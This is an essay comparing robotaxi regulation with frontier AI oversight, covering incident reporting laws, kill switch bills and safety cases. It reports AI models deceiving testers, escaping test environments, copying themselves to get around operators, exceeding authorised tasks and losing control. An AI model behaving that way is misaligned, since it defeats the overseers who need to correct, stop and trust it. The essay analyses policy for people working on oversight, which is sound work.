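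Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue the opposite in R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. In 2017, Congress considered two bills to create a federal framework for self-driving cars and override some state rules. Safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers objected, and neither bill passed. From 2018 to 2024, more than 278,000 people died on American roads.

Frazier and Thierer do not blame the opponents for all those deaths. They argue that excessive caution fills an "invisible graveyard" with people a delayed technology would have saved, and that the same could happen with AI. In their view, "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance."

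Waymo's injury record supports part of this argument. The argument is also right that doing nothing has victims, who are easy to overlook because nobody can name them.

But they write as though the evidence was already clear in 2017. Waymo's results in 2026 cannot show that the cars of 2017 were ready. Its driverless record starts in 2020, and the best independent study of that record covers about 50 million miles, ending in 2024. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg a few months after the 2017 debate.

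The figure of 278,000 deaths is also a misleading measure of what was at stake. Suppose Waymo had driven four million miles a week, its mileage in early 2026, throughout those seven years. Human drivers would have had about 17 deaths over that distance. To prevent even 1% of the 278,000, robotaxis would have had to drive about 230 billion miles without a death, more than 800 times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

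Something other than regulation, such as the technology or the cost of the cars, seems to have caused much of the delay in expanding robotaxi fleets, though friendlier laws might still have produced larger ones. Arizona has asked very little of robotaxi companies, yet in September 2026 Waymo had less than half as many cars in Phoenix as in San Francisco, where the rules are much stricter. This is a rough test because San Francisco is a better market for taxis, and it doesn't prove that regulation is harmless.

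Frazier and Thierer's principle that results should guide rules is a good one, but it depends on someone collecting the results. The insurers' institute could check Waymo's record because a federal order required companies to report their crashes. Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models. That could leave the public with fewer results to judge by, unless Congress also passed its own reporting law.

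### How other AI systems resemble robotaxis

Some faults appear only in use. Waymo tested its software before releasing it, but learned about the problem with school buses only once its cars were on public roads. Finding faults before release is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, because millions of people may use the model for purposes the developer has not imagined.

Copies of a model also share the same faults, as cars in a fleet do. A developer can likewise correct all the copies it hosts at once.

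The fix may fail, though, as Waymo's first school bus update did. An AI developer can train a model to stop the behaviour that testers noticed without removing its cause. The failure will also be harder to detect than it was in Austin, where a camera on every school bus showed whether the cars had stopped. If a model appears to stop deceiving its testers, it could have become either honest or better at deceiving them.

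Regulators depend on the developer's own account in both industries, but more so with AI. Robotaxis drive in public, so outsiders could expose both the Cruise dragging and Waymo's school bus violations. Outsiders can't see a model misbehave on its developer's servers.

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that AI companies had withheld information about losing control of unreleased models. The signatories, who were campaigning for regulation, did not specify what the companies had withheld. Still, part of the problem is that the accusation is hard to check.

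*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers, which build the most capable models, until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This should help, but the Cruise case gives reason for some suspicion of investigators paid by the company they investigate. Cruise's consultants did produce damaging findings, but only after the crash.

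### Where the comparison fails

A robotaxi can drive only where there are roads, and its designers limit it to some of them. California could bar Waymo from freeways because freeways are easy to identify. Such a line is much harder to draw around a general-purpose system. A regulator could stop a model from running programs unattended, for instance, but people use that ability for many kinds of harmless work.

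A company can take its robotaxis off the road, and an AI developer can switch off a model running on its own servers. Switching off the model is easier in one respect, because it doesn't leave a car stranded across a tram line. But this works only while the developer controls every copy. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves), or someone steals them, other people can copy and run the model, and the developer can't recall every copy.

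The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would address part of this. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such a switch is useful only if the model is still on computers the developer can reach.

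Some AI systems may be able to copy themselves and get around their operators, which a robotaxi cannot do. Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If she is right, keeping a model from the public is a weaker precaution than keeping a car in a depot, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

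Finally, we can judge Waymo by its crashes per million miles, but a general-purpose system has no obvious equivalent of a mile. Counting failures per conversation would give a request for a recipe the same weight as a week of unsupervised work on a bank's computers.

Even a good unit would not help much with the worst outcomes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a possible safety case for a large model, with an illustrative target of a risk below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to be 95% confident of meeting that target, so the case has to rest on something other than the model's operating record.

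The simplest option is an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it attempted to. The developer sets limits on dangerous capabilities and tests whether the model exceeds them. The sketch includes a margin for the model to become more capable after the tests. Once further training uses up that margin, the developer must write a new case, much as Koopman wants robotaxi companies to restart their mile count after a major update.

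The argument that a model lacks dangerous abilities gets weaker as models get stronger. The developer must then show that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use those abilities. Buhl and colleagues admitted in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for more dangerous systems. Robotaxi companies have never had to argue that their cars are unable to kill someone, since they can argue that it rarely happens and check whether that is true.

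### Can regulators wait for small harms?

In one example from the previous section, a software fault caused 17 incidents before the regulator acted. If each incident had a 1% chance of being very serious, the chance of at least one very serious incident would be 1 − 0.99^17, or about 16%.

A society may decide to accept a one in six chance of a "very serious" failure if that means a robotaxi badly injuring someone. The injury would be terrible for the victim, but the company could compensate them, fix the software and keep operating. The same chance is outrageous if the failure means an AI system doing irreversible damage to a whole country.

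In this example, full reporting would cut the number of incidents to eight and the risk to about 8%. Stopping the system immediately after the first incident would cut the risk to 1%. A rule that responds only after an incident can't reduce the risk further, so for this kind of harm the regulator has to act on evidence gathered before deployment.

The argument's weak point is that the 1% is invented. If the true figure is one in a million, waiting for 17 incidents adds almost no risk, and shutting down a useful system would do more harm than good. Frazier and Thierer could reasonably call a high figure a speculative fear. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because people can die waiting for a better medicine.

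We also need to know whether small failures have the same causes as large ones. A car that ignores a school bus's stop arm can hit a child without any further fault, so each illegal pass is a warning. It is less clear how a model that lies to a tester would go on to cause a disaster. Some small failures will be unrelated to large ones, and a dangerous model might have a large failure without any small ones first.

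For most uses of AI, these uncertainties are a reason to follow the robotaxi approach of starting small, counting failures and restricting the systems that fail. They justify more caution where a single failure could be irreversible, because a regulator can later relax rules that prove too strict but may be unable to undo the harm that lenient rules allowed. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California AI bill in 2024, he conceded that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

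### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The newspaper reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

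The reported problems were in how the model behaved in tests, which makes them precursors. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of them. It did better than Cruise, which kept its cars on the road after learning that one had dragged a woman. OpenAI's decision is also evidence that AI companies will sometimes hold back without a government making them.

However, OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision. It could also decide when a successor was good enough, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Waymo likewise judged its own repair good enough when it returned to freeways in the summer of 2026, but by November its cars were again driving into areas marked off with cones. Waymo's relapse doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 has the same faults as the model OpenAI shelved, but the public has little way to tell whether it does.

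Also, a parked car can't hurt anyone, but a developer that shelves a model's release can keep using the model for its own work.

### Reporting and stopping powers in December 2026

According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, California's SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has broader aims but includes special requirements for the most capable general-purpose models.

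| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline for reporting | Who can halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or stolen weights, if someone dies or is injured; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No agency has a specific power |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | No agency has a specific power |
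| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | The European Commission, which can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

SB 53 has the same weakness as the federal order on robotaxi crashes, which requires a report only if there is a physical impact. If a developer loses control of a model and regains it before anyone gets hurt, the company need not report it as a loss of control, even though a regulator could learn from such events before one causes an injury.

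The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that members of the House published in July 2026, would close this gap by counting any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone. It would treat the theft of a model's weights the same way. But the bill does not define loss of control, and Stix and colleagues found that people use the term for everything from a skid to human extinction. A company could therefore choose a narrow meaning in order to report less.

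SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count deception by a model as a reportable incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This makes some sense, because otherwise a developer that tested its models thoroughly would have more to report than one that didn't. But it also means the results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might not have been reportable. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use.

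None of the federal proposals is law yet. The sponsors' summaries of the FRONTIER Act and a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, call for incident reports but give no deadline. PYMNTS reported that a separate House bill would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents. That seems slow when a company may know about an incident within minutes, especially since robotaxi operators have five days to report a serious crash.

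The three main proposals differ most in how they would stop a model:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Independent organisations would check the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, its sponsor, had earlier called for independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).
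- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any use, including internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release.

The MONITOR Act most resembles California's permits for robotaxis. Hashim and colleagues consider it essentially a formal version of how the Trump administration already handles new models. They prefer the SAFE AI Act, which would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Testing before internal use is an advantage because a model may be able to do a lot before its release. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

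The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order only for a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No robotaxi failure so far has come close to that threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

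California's freeway order, by contrast, has no expiry date and leaves the burden of proof on Waymo. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to keep proving that the danger remained, using evidence that the developer mostly holds. Waymo needed about six months to fix its school bus problem. If an AI developer took that long, a provisional order followed by a final one would expire after a total of 135 days, before the fix was ready, unless the Secretary could prove the danger again.
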